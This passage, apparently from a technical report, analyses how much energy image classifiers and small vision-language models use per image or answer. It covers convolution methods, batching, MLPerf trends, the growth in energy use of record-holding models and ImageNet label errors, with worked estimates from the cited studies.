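A compiler or library has to choose a method for computing each convolution. Galvez, Cassagne and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Convolutions on Energy-constrained CPUs*, compared the main methods on five small computers, without using their GPUs. They measured power at the socket, at least 1,000 times a second.

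The direct method slides the filters over the image. The second method copies the numbers under each filter position into the rows of a table, which turns the convolution into one large matrix multiplication. This duplicates data, since neighbouring positions overlap, but processors are very good at matrix multiplication. Better versions build the table in small pieces. The Winograd method uses fewer multiplications but more additions. It computes a 2-by-2 block of results with a 3-by-3 filter in 16 multiplications, while the direct method takes 4 × 9 = 36, or 2.25 times as many.

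On a single ResNet-50 layer, the Winograd and matrix methods used the least energy because they were the fastest. Across the whole network, the matrix method used less energy than the Winograd method because the latter has to rearrange more data between layers. As with depthwise convolutions, data movement offset part of the saving in arithmetic.

Galvez and colleagues also found that using more processor cores nearly always reduced the energy per convolution. The efficiency cores in some of the chips used more energy than the fast ones, because they took much longer while the rest of the computer kept drawing power.

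The best setups used just under 60 millijoules for that single layer, which accounts for about 3% of ResNet-50's operations. That is almost seven times as much energy as the data-centre system in *MLPerf Power* uses for the whole network. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small computers because they handled one image at a time.

### Batch size

Starting each operation and fetching the parameters take the same time regardless of batch size, so a larger batch reduces the time these steps add per image.

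Suppose a batch takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per image. The card draws 100 W throughout, and the computation itself adds 0.1 J per image. For a batch of b images,

energy per image = 100 W × (0.010 s ÷ b + 0.0005 s) + 0.1 J = 1/b + 0.15 J

| Batch size | Time per batch (ms) | Images per second | Average power (W) | Energy per image (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.5 | 95 | 110 | 1.15 |
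| 8 | 14 | 571 | 157 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 26 | 1,231 | 223 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 74 | 1,730 | 273 | 0.16 |

Increasing the batch size from 1 image to 8 saves three quarters of the energy per image, but going from 32 to 128 saves only about a tenth more, because each image's share of the batch's fixed energy is already small. Yang and colleagues measured a curve of this shape for EfficientViT, an efficient vision transformer. With very large batches, energy per image can rise slightly, because the software may switch to slower methods that need less memory.

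In the example, the card draws two and a half times as much power at a batch size of 128 as at 1, but it processes images 18 times as fast, so it uses a seventh of the energy per image. High power draw is therefore often a sign that a card is being used efficiently. At their best batch sizes, all the models that Yang and colleagues tested on the A100 ran close to its power limit. Once a card is at its limit, a model can only get faster by using less energy per image.

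### Two exceptions in the queue experiment

When images arrive at a fixed rate, as in the experiment by Yarally and colleagues, the idle energy per image is the same for every batch size. Batching could then change only the energy above idle, which is the extra power the card draws while working multiplied by the working time per image. It saves energy only if it shortens the working time per image by a larger factor than it raises the extra power.

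For AlexNet, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, larger batches usually saved energy. Yarally and colleagues recommend batches of 32 images for AlexNet and the transformer, and 128 or more for ConvNeXt. Larger batches also add delay, since a batch of 128 takes eight seconds to fill when images arrive at 16 per second.

DenseNet used the least energy with batches of 16 or fewer images. Its peak power rose from 72.5 W with batches of one or two to 163 W with batches of 128. If the card idles at 50 W, power above idle rose fivefold, so batching would have had to make DenseNet more than five times as fast per image to save any energy above idle. Batching may not have sped it up that much, because DenseNet rereads the outputs of earlier layers, and that traffic grows with the batch. Yarally and colleagues suggest that DenseNet handles images in parallel badly because all its layers stay occupied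 until an image is finished. This explanation is less convincing, since a GPU generally works through layers one after another, however they are connected. Errors in the power sensor could also have contributed.

Batch size made virtually no difference to ShuffleNetV2's energy use per image. A likely reason is that the model does so little work per image that idle power far outweighs any saving. AlexNet did benefit from batching. It has 27 times as many parameters to fetch for each batch, so it gains more from sharing them among many images. Yarally and colleagues point out that ShuffleNetV2's peak power barely depended on batch size, but the same was true of AlexNet, which makes this a less likely explanation.

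### ResNet-50 in MLPerf

The best record of how the same model runs on changing hardware comes from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the same networks on their own systems, must reach a set accuracy, and may also submit power measurements. For data-centre and smaller "edge" systems, a certified meter records the power of the whole machine for at least a minute. Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 such results from 60 systems.

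Combined with the rated and collected figures above, their result gives a rough history of one ResNet-50 classification:

| Hardware and number format | Energy per image (J) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTX 680 (2012), 32-bit | 0.48 | peak speed and rated power |
| V100 (2018), 32-bit | 0.24 | measured speed, rated power |
| V100 (2018), mixed precision | 0.089 | measured speed, rated power |
| T4 (2018), mixed precision | 0.058 | measured speed, rated power |
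| Data-centre system in *MLPerf Power* (2024) | 0.0087 | measured for the whole system |

The total fall is probably larger than 55-fold, because the first figure is based on the GTX 680's peak speed and excludes the rest of the computer, while the last covers the whole machine. A 55-fold fall over 12 years is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 40% a year, the same rate that Epoch AI found for the leading chips. An ordinary service has probably saved less, because the companies that submit results tune their systems much more carefully than most users would.

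Efficiency gains on ResNet-50 have slowed. On edge systems, efficiency levelled off at about 1.5 times that of the first round, and Tschand and colleagues found a plateau over the last three rounds they studied. One edge system appeared in four consecutive rounds with identical hardware, and software changes alone improved its efficiency by a factor of 1.28 by lowering its power draw while its speed stayed almost the same.

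The smallest devices improved by a factor of more than 1,000. They run a much smaller ResNet on images of 32 by 32 pixels, which takes 326 times fewer operations and 322 times less energy than the data-centre version. Energy per operation is therefore nearly the same on a chip that draws milliwatts as on a server that draws kilowatts.

The data in *MLPerf Power* end in 2024, and attention has since moved to other tasks. The April 2026 round added tests for the object detector YOLO and for text-to-video generation, according to MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's report on the September round gives results for three language models but none for image classifiers.

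## Energy per image from 2012 to 2026

Better chips and software cut the energy of one ResNet-50 classification about 55-fold in twelve years, but most of the field moved on to other networks. The most accurate models grew much faster than chips improved, and their estimated energy per image rose about 450-fold between 2012 and 2021. The estimate for the median model rose less than twofold. Power-sensor measurements cover far fewer networks than these estimates, and whether they show a rise or a fall depends largely on which networks the researchers picked. General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can use hundreds of joules per answer.

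### AlexNet and ViT-G/14 on cards of their own time

The energy per image of each year's most accurate model grew exponentially even though chips improved, and two models from the tables by Desislavov and colleagues show why.

AlexNet, from 2012, needs 1.42 GFLOPs to classify an image. The GTX 680, a graphics card from the same year, performs 15.85 GFLOPs per joule at its rated speed and power, so one classification takes 0.090 J. ViT-G/14, from 2021, needs about 5,270 GFLOPs per image. The A100, a 2020 card, performs about 131 GFLOPs per joule on image models, so one classification takes about 40 J.

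Energy per image rose about 450-fold, because the number of operations rose 3,700-fold while chips became only 8.3 times as efficient. Operations doubled almost 12 times and efficiency about 3 times, so, measured in doublings, better chips offset about a quarter of the growth in operations.

The same division works for the record holders in between, again with a card from about the same time:

| Year | Most accurate model | GFLOPs per image | Card | GFLOPs per joule | Estimated energy per image (J) |
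| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1.42 | GTX 680 | 16 | 0.09 |
| 2014 | VGG-19 | 39 | GTX 980 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 2015 | Inception V3 | 11 | GTX 980 | 30 | 0.38 |
| 2016 | Inception-ResNet V2 | 26 | GTX 980 | 30 | 0.87 |
| 2017 | PNASNet-5 | 50 | GTX 1080 | 49 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 (32×48d) | 306 | V100 | 119 | 2.6 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 | 1,040 | V100 | 119 | 8.7 |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | about 5,270 | A100 | 131 | 40 |

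An exponential curve describes the growth only roughly. Energy per image rose more than 14-fold in the first two years, did not rise from 2014 to 2017, and then rose about 40-fold. PNASNet-5 used slightly less energy than VGG-19 by this estimate and was 10.5 percentage points more accurate.

The 40 J for ViT-G/14 could be wrong by a factor of two or three. It assumes that the A100 performs 131 GFLOPs per joule, a figure based mostly on the speeds of convolutional networks. For language models, which are transformers like ViT-G/14, Desislavov and colleagues estimate 183 GFLOPs per joule, which would lower the 40 J to 29 J. But when researchers checked estimates of this kind against a power sensor, the estimates were about three times too low on average.

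AlexNet's 0.09 J is probably further off than the transformer's figure, because the estimate assumes peak speed, which small networks rarely approach. A huge transformer gets closer because it uses large matrix multiplications. The true ratio between the two models is therefore probably lower than 450. The ratio also depends on which model ends the series. The EfficientNet-L2 version that reached 90.2% accuracy in 2021 would take 8 J on an A100, 89 times AlexNet's figure.

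Desislavov and colleagues compare these figures with the energy use of the human body. One classification with ViT-G/14 takes as much energy as a body uses in 0.4 seconds.

Their data end in 2021. The 22-billion-parameter vision transformer from 2023 needs roughly 11,000 GFLOPs for a 224-pixel image. If image models reach the same share of rated efficiency on an H100 as on an A100, it would use about 47 J per image, compared with 7 J for ViT-G/14 at the same image size. This figure is a guess built on two estimates, but there is no sign in it that the largest models' compute per image had stopped growing faster than chip efficiency.

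### The nearly flat line through all models

Desislavov and colleagues concede that the almost horizontal line fitted to all their classifiers could still represent slow exponential growth, because the scale is logarithmic, and that a few extreme models may have affected its slope.

Medians are less sensitive to extreme models. The collection's six networks from 2012 to 2014 have a median of about 4 GFLOPs, which takes 0.19 J on a GTX 780 Ti, a card from 2013. The 24 entries from 2021 have a median of about 43 GFLOPs, which takes 0.33 J on an A100. Operations rose 11-fold and energy 1.8-fold. "Almost flat" is a fair description of the energy trend, although it slopes slightly upward.

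Part of the flatness comes from which models are in the collection. VGG-16 and VGG-19 each take more than 1 J on a 2014 card, and they raise the left end of the line because the collection has so few early models. From 2017 on, it includes many networks designed to be small. EfficientNet-B0, for example, takes less than 0.01 J on a V100 by this method, although the method is least reliable for small networks.

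Still, the data support the main conclusion that accuracy could keep rising with almost no change in energy. An A100 can perform 11.7 GFLOPs with 0.09 J, AlexNet's energy per image. CrossViT-15, a transformer from 2021, needs 11.6 GFLOPs per image and reaches 81.5% accuracy, 25 percentage points more than AlexNet.

### Five networks on one GTX 1080

Yarally and colleagues measured AlexNet, DenseNet, ShuffleNetV2, the vision transformer and ConvNeXt on a single card. Newer networks generally used more energy per image at all four image arrival rates. ConvNeXt, the newest, used 131% more than AlexNet. ShuffleNetV2 was the exception and used about as much as AlexNet.

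Over the same period, accuracy rose 35% relative to AlexNet's. Yarally and colleagues conclude that energy use has risen much more steeply than accuracy and question whether this increase in energy use was necessary.

The 35% increase in accuracy looks too low. AlexNet's accuracy in a single pass is 56.5%, so a 35% increase would bring it to only 76.3%. Even the smallest standard ConvNeXt reaches 82.1%, which would be a 45% increase. Yarally and colleagues refer to an online leaderboard for their accuracy figures, and the most likely explanation is that the leaderboard's score for AlexNet was higher than 56.5%, perhaps because predictions were averaged over several crops of each picture. If so, the comparison uses the accuracy from several passes but the energy of only one.

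The reported finding that ShuffleNetV2 performs no worse than AlexNet or DenseNet has a similar problem. ShuffleNetV2 clearly beats AlexNet, but in the collection by Desislavov and colleagues, the standard version reaches 69.4% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the smallest DenseNet. A larger ShuffleNetV2 would do better but would need more operations.

### Why the increase was 131% and not twentyfold

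Yarally and colleagues appear to have used the base size of ConvNeXt, which needs about 31 GFLOPs per image. That is 22 times as many as AlexNet needs, but ConvNeXt used only slightly more than twice as much energy.

Most of the difference probably comes from idle power. When images arrive at a fixed rate and the card keeps up, the ratio between two networks' energy per image equals the ratio between their average power draws. The highest peak power draw in this experiment was 186 W. If the card draws 50 W while it waits, two networks' energy per image could differ by at most a factor of 3.7, however much their amounts of arithmetic differed.

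AlexNet is also far too small to use much of the card's capacity. At 128 images per second, the fastest rate in the experiment, it needs 182 billion operations per second, or 2% of the GTX 1080's peak speed. ConvNeXt needs 3.9 trillion, or 44%, which is probably close to the most it can achieve on this card. The experiment therefore compares a card that is almost unused with one that, at the highest rate, is close to its practical limit.

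At 128 images per second, images piled up in the queue, which Yarally and colleagues attribute to the GPU. That is plausible for ConvNeXt, but for AlexNet, another part of the system, such as the program that loads the images, more likely couldn't keep up.

If the card were never idle, the gap between the two networks would be wider than 2.3-fold. It would probably still be less than 22-fold, because small networks tend to use more energy per operation even when they run without pauses.

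With the method of Desislavov and colleagues, ConvNeXt on an A100 takes 31 ÷ 131 = 0.24 J per image, which is 2.6 times the 0.09 J of AlexNet on a GTX 680. Yarally and colleagues measured a similar increase, 2.3-fold, but the agreement is a coincidence, so neither figure can be used to check the other. The estimated increase is small because eight years of better chips offset most of the extra operations. Yarally and colleagues used the same chip throughout, and its idle power masked most of the effect of the extra operations.

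### What a line through five networks can show

Yarally and colleagues describe the relation between publication date and energy as linear, with no sign of levelling off. Five points are very few to support this, and each depends on which size of the model they chose. ConvNeXt, the last point, comes in versions from 9 to several hundred GFLOPs, and the smallest would have put that point much lower.

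A measurement of other networks gives the opposite trend. Sancar (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Open-Source Deep Learning Models in Terms of Energy Consumption*, ran six convolutional networks on an RTX 2070, a gaming card from Nvidia's 2018 generation, and logged the card's power while each network classified 3,925 pictures. In the table below, the years and operation counts come from the collection by Desislavov and colleagues:

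| Network | Year | GFLOPs per image | Images per second | Average power (W) | Energy per image (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 39 | 98 | 108 | 1.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 7.6 | 136 | 72 | 0.53 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 5.7 | 100 | 67 | 0.67 |
| Xception | 2016 | 16.8 | 120 | 72 | 0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 0.60 | 131 | 30 | 0.23 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 0.78 | 128 | 36 | 0.28 |

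Energy per image tends to fall with release year across these six networks, even on an unchanged chip. EfficientNet-B0 came out five years after VGG-19, uses a quarter of the energy and is almost five percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. Each study's trend is in the right direction for the networks it measured, but this table alone doesn't show that image classification in general has become steadily more efficient. Yarally and colleagues looked for networks that were state of the art when they appeared, while Sancar chose widely used ones, two of which are lightweight designs from the later years.

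The energy differences in Sancar's table are again much smaller than the differences in operation counts. VGG-19 needs 66 times as many operations as MobileNetV2 but used only 4.8 times as much energy. No queue limited the speed here, yet all six networks ran at 98 to 136 images per second. At that speed, MobileNetV2 performs 79 billion operations per second, less than 1% of the peak speed of the RTX 2080, the next card up in the range, so the test card must have spent most of its time waiting for images.

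The absolute figures are high for the same reason. Sancar's 0.53 J for ResNet-50 covers only the graphics card, but it is about 60 times the 0.0087 J that a whole data-centre system used in the MLPerf tests. How ResNet-50 is run affects its energy per image far more than any difference in the table.

### Older measurements, and a study from 2025

Li, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured joules per image before most of these networks existed. They ran four convolutional networks on CPUs and GPUs with different software libraries and found that the GPUs used less energy. As Desislavov and colleagues point out, the measurements were of a training step, which takes about three times as much arithmetic as a classification, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures above.

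Canziani, Paszke and Culurciello (2016) studied inference. They compared the accuracy, memory use, operation count, running time and power of 14 ImageNet models on a Jetson TX1, Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices. Both studies cover a few networks on the hardware of their time, and Desislavov and colleagues gave this as their reason for collecting data over a longer period.

Aquino-Brítez, García-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Energy Consumption Index for Deep Learning Models*, covered almost the same period as Yarally and colleagues with six networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B3, the smallest Swin and ConvNeXt-T. They used two gaming cards of similar age, a TITAN Xp and a GTX 1080 Ti. To test inference, they had each network classify 1,000 pictures, repeated this 15 times, and measured the energy with an external meter.

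ResNet-18, from 2015, ranked first on both cards by an index that divides accuracy by energy. The accuracy measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the share of correct answers that guessing would produce. AlexNet and EfficientNet-B3 were in the middle. VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-T were at the bottom, although they came out eight years apart. Swin ranked above these two and below AlexNet on the GTX 1080 Ti, and was about level with VGG-16 on the TITAN Xp.

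The ranking shows no clear trend over time, but it is weaker evidence about ImageNet classifiers than the choice of networks might suggest. The pictures came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as golf balls and churches. The extra arithmetic in newer models is mostly for making hard distinctions, which helps little on a test this easy. Aquino-Brítez and colleagues also trained the networks themselves, for at most about 20 minutes each. A slow network processes fewer pictures in that time, so ConvNeXt-T may rank low partly because its training was unfinished.

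In their breakdown, the GPU accounted for 49–59% of the inference energy that a software tool attributed to the computer's GPU, CPU and memory. The tool assumes that memory draws 3 W for every 8 GB instead of measuring it. The GPU's share was about 50% for AlexNet and 58–59% for Swin and ConvNeXt-T, so the ratio of a new network's energy use to an old one's is somewhat higher for the GPU alone than for all three components together. If ConvNeXt-T used twice as much energy as AlexNet across all three, it would use about 2.4 times as much on the GPU.

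### From labels to answers

Many people now show a picture to a general vision-language model and ask about it. An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 fixed labels, while a vision-language model can read a sign, count cars or describe a scene, and it writes its answer as free text. Because the tasks differ, the vision-language model's joules per answer don't extend the trend in joules per image, but they do show how energy use changes when someone uses a general model for a job that a classifier could do.

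The model produces an answer in three steps:

1. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns them into image tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process.
2. The language model processes the image tokens and the words of the question all at once.
3. It writes the answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

In the second step, the chip reads the language model's parameters from memory and uses them for hundreds of tokens. In the third, it reads them all again for every token it writes, so the arithmetic units spend most of the step waiting for memory. A fully connected layer has the same problem when it processes one image at a time.

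Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, measured what this costs. They tested five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a laptop with an RTX 3070 and on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer that draws about 15 W. For a given model and device, average power varied by less than 5%, whatever the picture, its resolution or the question. Energy therefore depended almost entirely on time, and a simple formula described it well:

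energy = power × (a × input tokens + b × output tokens + c)

InternVL3-1B, the smallest of the five models, drew 52 W on the laptop. It took 0.28 milliseconds per input token and 3.14 milliseconds per output token, plus a fixed delay of 178 milliseconds. With 300 input tokens, a three-token answer therefore takes about 0.27 seconds and uses 14 J, while a 398-token description takes about 1.5 seconds and uses 79 J. Across the five models, an output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token.

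On the Jetson, Zhan and colleagues found that InternVL3-1B used 28 J on average to name the main object in one word and 291 J to describe the image, of which 264 J went into writing the answer. Busy scenes also took more energy than simple ones, mainly because the model wrote more about them. Describing images of the same size took between 104 and 428 J.

The paper's title is more accurate for descriptions than for labels. In the one-word case, which most resembles classification, writing the answer took only 4% of the processing time, and processing the picture and the question used nearly all of the 28 J.

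Processing the input can use a lot of energy in other cases too. InternVL3-1B resizes every picture to the same size, so it always uses the same number of image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-3B uses more tokens for larger pictures, from 73 at 224 by 224 pixels to 1,033 at 896 by 896. At the larger size, processing the input took 54% of the energy even when the model wrote a full description.

### Whole-board measurements on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson

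Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, measured the whole board's power draw, including the cooling fan and power-conversion losses. They ran Qwen2-VL-2B on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on AI accelerator and a Jetson Orin Nano. The 30 requests ranged from short factual questions to long conversations, and the answers averaged about 119 tokens.

| Model and device | Request | Output tokens (average) | Energy per answer (J) |
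| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-1B, Jetson Orin NX | name the main object | 3 | 28 |
| InternVL3-1B, Jetson Orin NX | describe the image | 398 | 291 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Jetson Orin NX | name the main object | 3 | about 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Jetson Orin NX | describe the image | 102 | 324 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, Raspberry Pi with accelerator | 30 mixed requests | 119 | 64 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, Jetson Orin Nano, GPU | 30 mixed requests | 119 | 78 |
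| Qwen2-VL-2B, Jetson Orin Nano, CPU only | 30 mixed requests | 120 | 124 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, Raspberry Pi, CPU only | 30 mixed requests | 118 | 212 |

The first four rows come from Zhan and colleagues and the last four from Liao and colleagues. Liao and colleagues also ran a smaller test, using 25 of the requests and pictures of three sizes, and measured 50 to 58 J on the Pi's accelerator and 57 to 66 J on the Jetson's GPU.

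The two groups' energy figures are not quite comparable. Zhan and colleagues used the Jetson's built-in sensor. Liao and colleagues checked the corresponding sensor on their own Jetson against an external meter and found that it registered only about three quarters of the power going into the board. If the Orin NX's sensor has the same error, the 28 J for a one-word answer would be about 37 J.

Liao and colleagues separated the energy used for the image from the energy used for the answer by forcing the model to generate answers of fixed lengths, from 1 to 256 tokens. With a large image on the Jetson's GPU, each request took 6.6 J plus 0.58 J per output token. Generating a 119-token answer therefore takes 69 J, ten times as much as everything before it. The input in that test was 1,234 tokens long, and the language model does about the same arithmetic for each input token as for each output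 token. It therefore did ten times as much arithmetic on the input as on the answer for a tenth of the energy, so an operation count would be a very poor guide to the energy use of such a model.

The Pi's accelerator used more fixed energy per answer than the Jetson's GPU, but less energy per output token. The Jetson therefore used less energy for answers shorter than about 40 tokens, and the Pi used less for longer ones.

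### A general model in place of a classifier

The fixed-length test also gives an estimate of the energy needed to produce only a label. A request with an image 448 pixels wide took 1.7 J plus 0.56 J per output token on the Jetson's GPU, so a three-token answer would take about 3.4 J. On the Pi it would take about 10 J. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a one-word answer took 28 J with InternVL3-1B and about 87 J with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Naming the main object with these small models therefore takes roughly 3 to 90 J.

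The six classifiers in Sancar's test used 0.23 to 1.10 J per image on a card that was mostly idle. These figures cover only the card's power, and the whole computer would have used perhaps twice as much. Even so, the least efficient classifier probably used less energy than the most efficient vision-language model, and MobileNetV2 used far less than any of the vision-language models. The gap would be larger still if the classifier ran on a busy data-centre system, where ResNet-50 uses less than 0.01 J per image.

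The energy figures do not show how well each model performs. A vision-language model that answers "dog" may have named the main object correctly, but the answer would be wrong on ImageNet, whose labels distinguish 120 dog breeds. In the test by Liao and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-2B correctly answered 60–64% of 25 gradable requests. These included arithmetic and reading values from documents, which ImageNet classifiers cannot do, so the score is not comparable to ImageNet accuracy.

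Both groups also processed one request at a time, which is normal for a robot or a home camera but not for a large online service. When a data centre handles many requests together, the chip can read the parameters once and use them to write a token of every answer in the batch. That should reduce the energy used to write long answers much more than the energy used to process the picture. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether writing the answer would still use more energy than processing the picture.

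## The energy cost of each further gain in accuracy

Among Yang and colleagues' 1,200 ImageNet classifiers, each tenfold rise in energy per image brought a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. For the most accurate models at each energy level, the first tenfold rise took top-1 accuracy from about 40% to 80%, the second took it to 87%, the third took it to 90%, and the fourth added almost nothing.

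These numbers describe the accuracy-energy frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and energy per image. The frontier shows the least energy that any of the 1,200 models uses to reach a given accuracy. Most of the models lie below it, and many use far more energy for the same accuracy.

### The same gains counted as errors

Percentage points can make late progress look worse than it is. Going from 98% to 99% is a gain of one point, but it halves the number of mistakes. A fairer test is to ask what share of the remaining errors each step removes:

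| Tenfold rise in energy | Accuracy | Error | Share of errors removed | Extra energy per avoided error (first rise = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 40% → 80% | 60% → 20% | 67% | 1 |
| Second | 80% → 87% | 20% → 13% | 35% | 57 |
| Third | 87% → 90% | 13% → 10% | 23% | about 1,300 |

The gains in accuracy also shrink on this scale, though less sharply. The last column combines two effects, because each tenfold rise in energy adds ten times as many joules as the previous one and also removes fewer errors.

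The first row makes small increases in energy look more useful than they are, because the frontier starts with models less accurate than AlexNet, and few people would use a classifier that is wrong 60% of the time. If the comparison starts at 80% accuracy, a hundredfold increase in energy halves the errors.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues similarly argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that, in theory, reducing a model's error by a factor of k takes at least k⁴ times as much computation. Halving the error would therefore take at least 16 times as much. They were mainly concerned with training, and they concluded that progress along these lines would become economically and environmentally unsustainable. On the energy frontier, the equivalent exponent is about 2 for the first tenfold rise in energy, 5 for the second and 9 for the third.

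### What "double-exponential" means

Yang and colleagues fitted a nested logarithm to the frontier, that is, the logarithm of a logarithm:

accuracy = a + b × log(log(energy))

With an ordinary logarithm, every tenfold rise in energy adds the same number of percentage points, whereas with a nested one, each equal gain requires doubling the number of tenfold rises. For example, if going from one tenfold rise to two adds 5 points, the next 5 points take two more tenfold rises, and the 5 after that take four more.

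Solving the formula for energy turns both logarithms into exponentials, which is where the term "double-exponential" comes from:

energy = 10^(10^((accuracy − a) ÷ b))

The table below shows how much this differs from ordinary exponential growth. The middle column assumes that every three additional points of accuracy take ten times the energy, as they did between 87% and 90%. The right-hand column uses a nested logarithmic curve that passes through the rounded frontier figures for 80%, 87% and 90%. Both columns give energy relative to a model with 90% accuracy.

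| Accuracy | Ordinary exponential | Double exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 92% | 4.6 | 11 |
| 94% | 22 | 340 |
| 96% | 100 | 46,000 |
| 98% | 460 | 53 million |
| 100% | 2,200 | 1.3 trillion |

Yang and colleagues use the word "double-exponential" only in the title of their 2024 paper. They don't give the fitted formula or its error, so readers can't check how much better a nested logarithm fits the frontier than another curve that flattens.

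*The Hidden Joules*, the 2025 ICML version, no longer has the word in its title. Adámek is no longer an author, and the abstract now describes a "steep decline" in accuracy gains relative to energy instead of a "steep diminishing return". The paper still covers 1,200 models, and Yang and Armour still present the shrinking gains as their main finding. The title change may reflect doubts about the curve or may just be editorial. The shrinking gains are visible in the measurements without fitting a curve.

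### 207 MWh per image

Yang and colleagues extend their curve to 100% accuracy and get 207 MWh for a single image. That is roughly what 20 American homes use in a year, and about 19 billion times the 40 J estimated for ViT-G/14.

The figure illustrates diminishing returns, but it is very sensitive to the choice of curve. The nested logarithm in the table above multiplies the energy of a 90% model by 1.3 trillion. If that model uses 0.6 J, the result is about 215 MWh, so a curve of this kind can produce the published number. But a nested logarithm drawn through the points at 40%, 80% and 87% reaches 100% at only about 15,000 times the energy of the 90% model, or 2.4 Wh. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 100 million, even though the curves are of the same type and are drawn through overlapping sets of points.

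Other types of curve never reach 100%. The second tenfold rise in energy added 7 points of accuracy and the third added 3. If each later gain is also three sevenths of the one before, accuracy levels off just above 92%, however much energy the model uses. This curve passes through 80%, 87% and 90% exactly, as the first nested logarithm does. For the fourth tenfold rise it predicts 91.3%, while the two nested logarithms predict 92% and 94%. Measured accuracy stayed close to 90%, so this curve is the closest of the three.

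A nested logarithm has no upper limit, so it eventually gives accuracies above 100%. It can be a useful summary of the measured range, but it is a poor basis for a forecast a trillion times beyond that range.

### What a perfect score would require

Many of ImageNet's official labels are wrong, so a score of 100% would not show perfect vision, no matter how much energy the model used.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Are we done with ImageNet?* They had several models propose labels for each validation image and asked people which ones were right. Measured against the new labels, recent models had improved substantially less than the official scores implied. By these labels, 15.7% of the official ones are wrong, according to Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*

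The newest and most thorough relabelling is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, who drew boxes around the objects that stand out in each of the 50,000 validation images. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake from North America, and the team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah. The results were as follows:

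| Type of image | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One class present, official label right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes present, official label is one of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| ImageNet classes present, official label is none of them | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| No ImageNet class present | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last two rows are the wrong labels, which make up about 12% of the total. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, covered 625 of the classes and found that about 5% of the images had no valid class.

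A classifier that named only objects actually in the picture could therefore score at most 87.9%, and only if it always guessed correctly which of several objects the official label refers to. If it guessed right half the time, it would score about 73%. The third tenfold rise in energy, which accompanies the gain in accuracy from 87% to 90%, thus occurs around the highest score such a classifier could get.

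Models can exceed that score by learning patterns in the original labelling. Results for individual models from Volkov and colleagues allow an estimate of how often this happens. EVA-02, a large vision transformer, matches the official label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that contain an ImageNet class. It names an object that is really there on 42,570 images, so at least 1,370 or so of its matches must come from the 4,150 images with a wrong label. EVA-02 therefore repeats the wrong label on at least about a third of those 4,150 images, and it names a correct class on about another third.

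The same calculation for two convolutional networks gives lower minimums:

| Model | Accuracy, official labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Accuracy, one class and right label | Wrong labels repeated (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 21% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 27% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 33% |

All four columns exclude images with no ImageNet class. Between EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02, the official score rises by 4.3 points and the corrected score by 3.2, about a quarter less. A likely explanation is that the training and test images went through the same labelling process. If that process makes systematic mistakes, such as regularly confusing two species of snake, a good enough model will learn them.

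Large models still gain accuracy when the labels are corrected. On images with one class and a correct label, the error halves, from 6.2% to 3.1%. On the official labels, it falls by a third, from 12.9% to 8.7%. At high accuracy, the official score therefore overstates the gain in percentage points and understates the share of genuine mistakes that the better model avoids.

The relabelling also contains errors. The annotators weren't wildlife experts and saw suggestions from models while they worked. Guo compared the two relabellings and found that they agree on whether the official label is right for only 86% of images.

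Guo also ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and looked at the 1,892 validation images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong official label. Only 204 images, or 0.4% of the validation set, were fair tests of the models, showing a single class and carrying the correct label. To score 100%, a model would have to give the official label for all 1,892 images, including more than a thousand whose label is wrong.

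### Four families of network

Yang and colleagues also compared convolutional networks, transformers, hybrids that combine convolution with attention, and multilayer perceptrons, which use only fully connected layers. Multilayer perceptrons usually process an image in patches, as vision transformers do, but without attention.

The most accurate models are mostly large transformers such as EVA-02, while small convolutional networks such as the MobileNets are common among the models that use the least energy. Hybrids of the two overlap with both groups, since designers have built some for phones and others for record accuracy. Multilayer perceptrons tend to be less accurate than transformers that use similar amounts of energy.

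It would be easy to conclude that attention is worth its energy for high accuracy and that convolution is the thriftier choice. But the families differ in several other ways that affect accuracy or energy:

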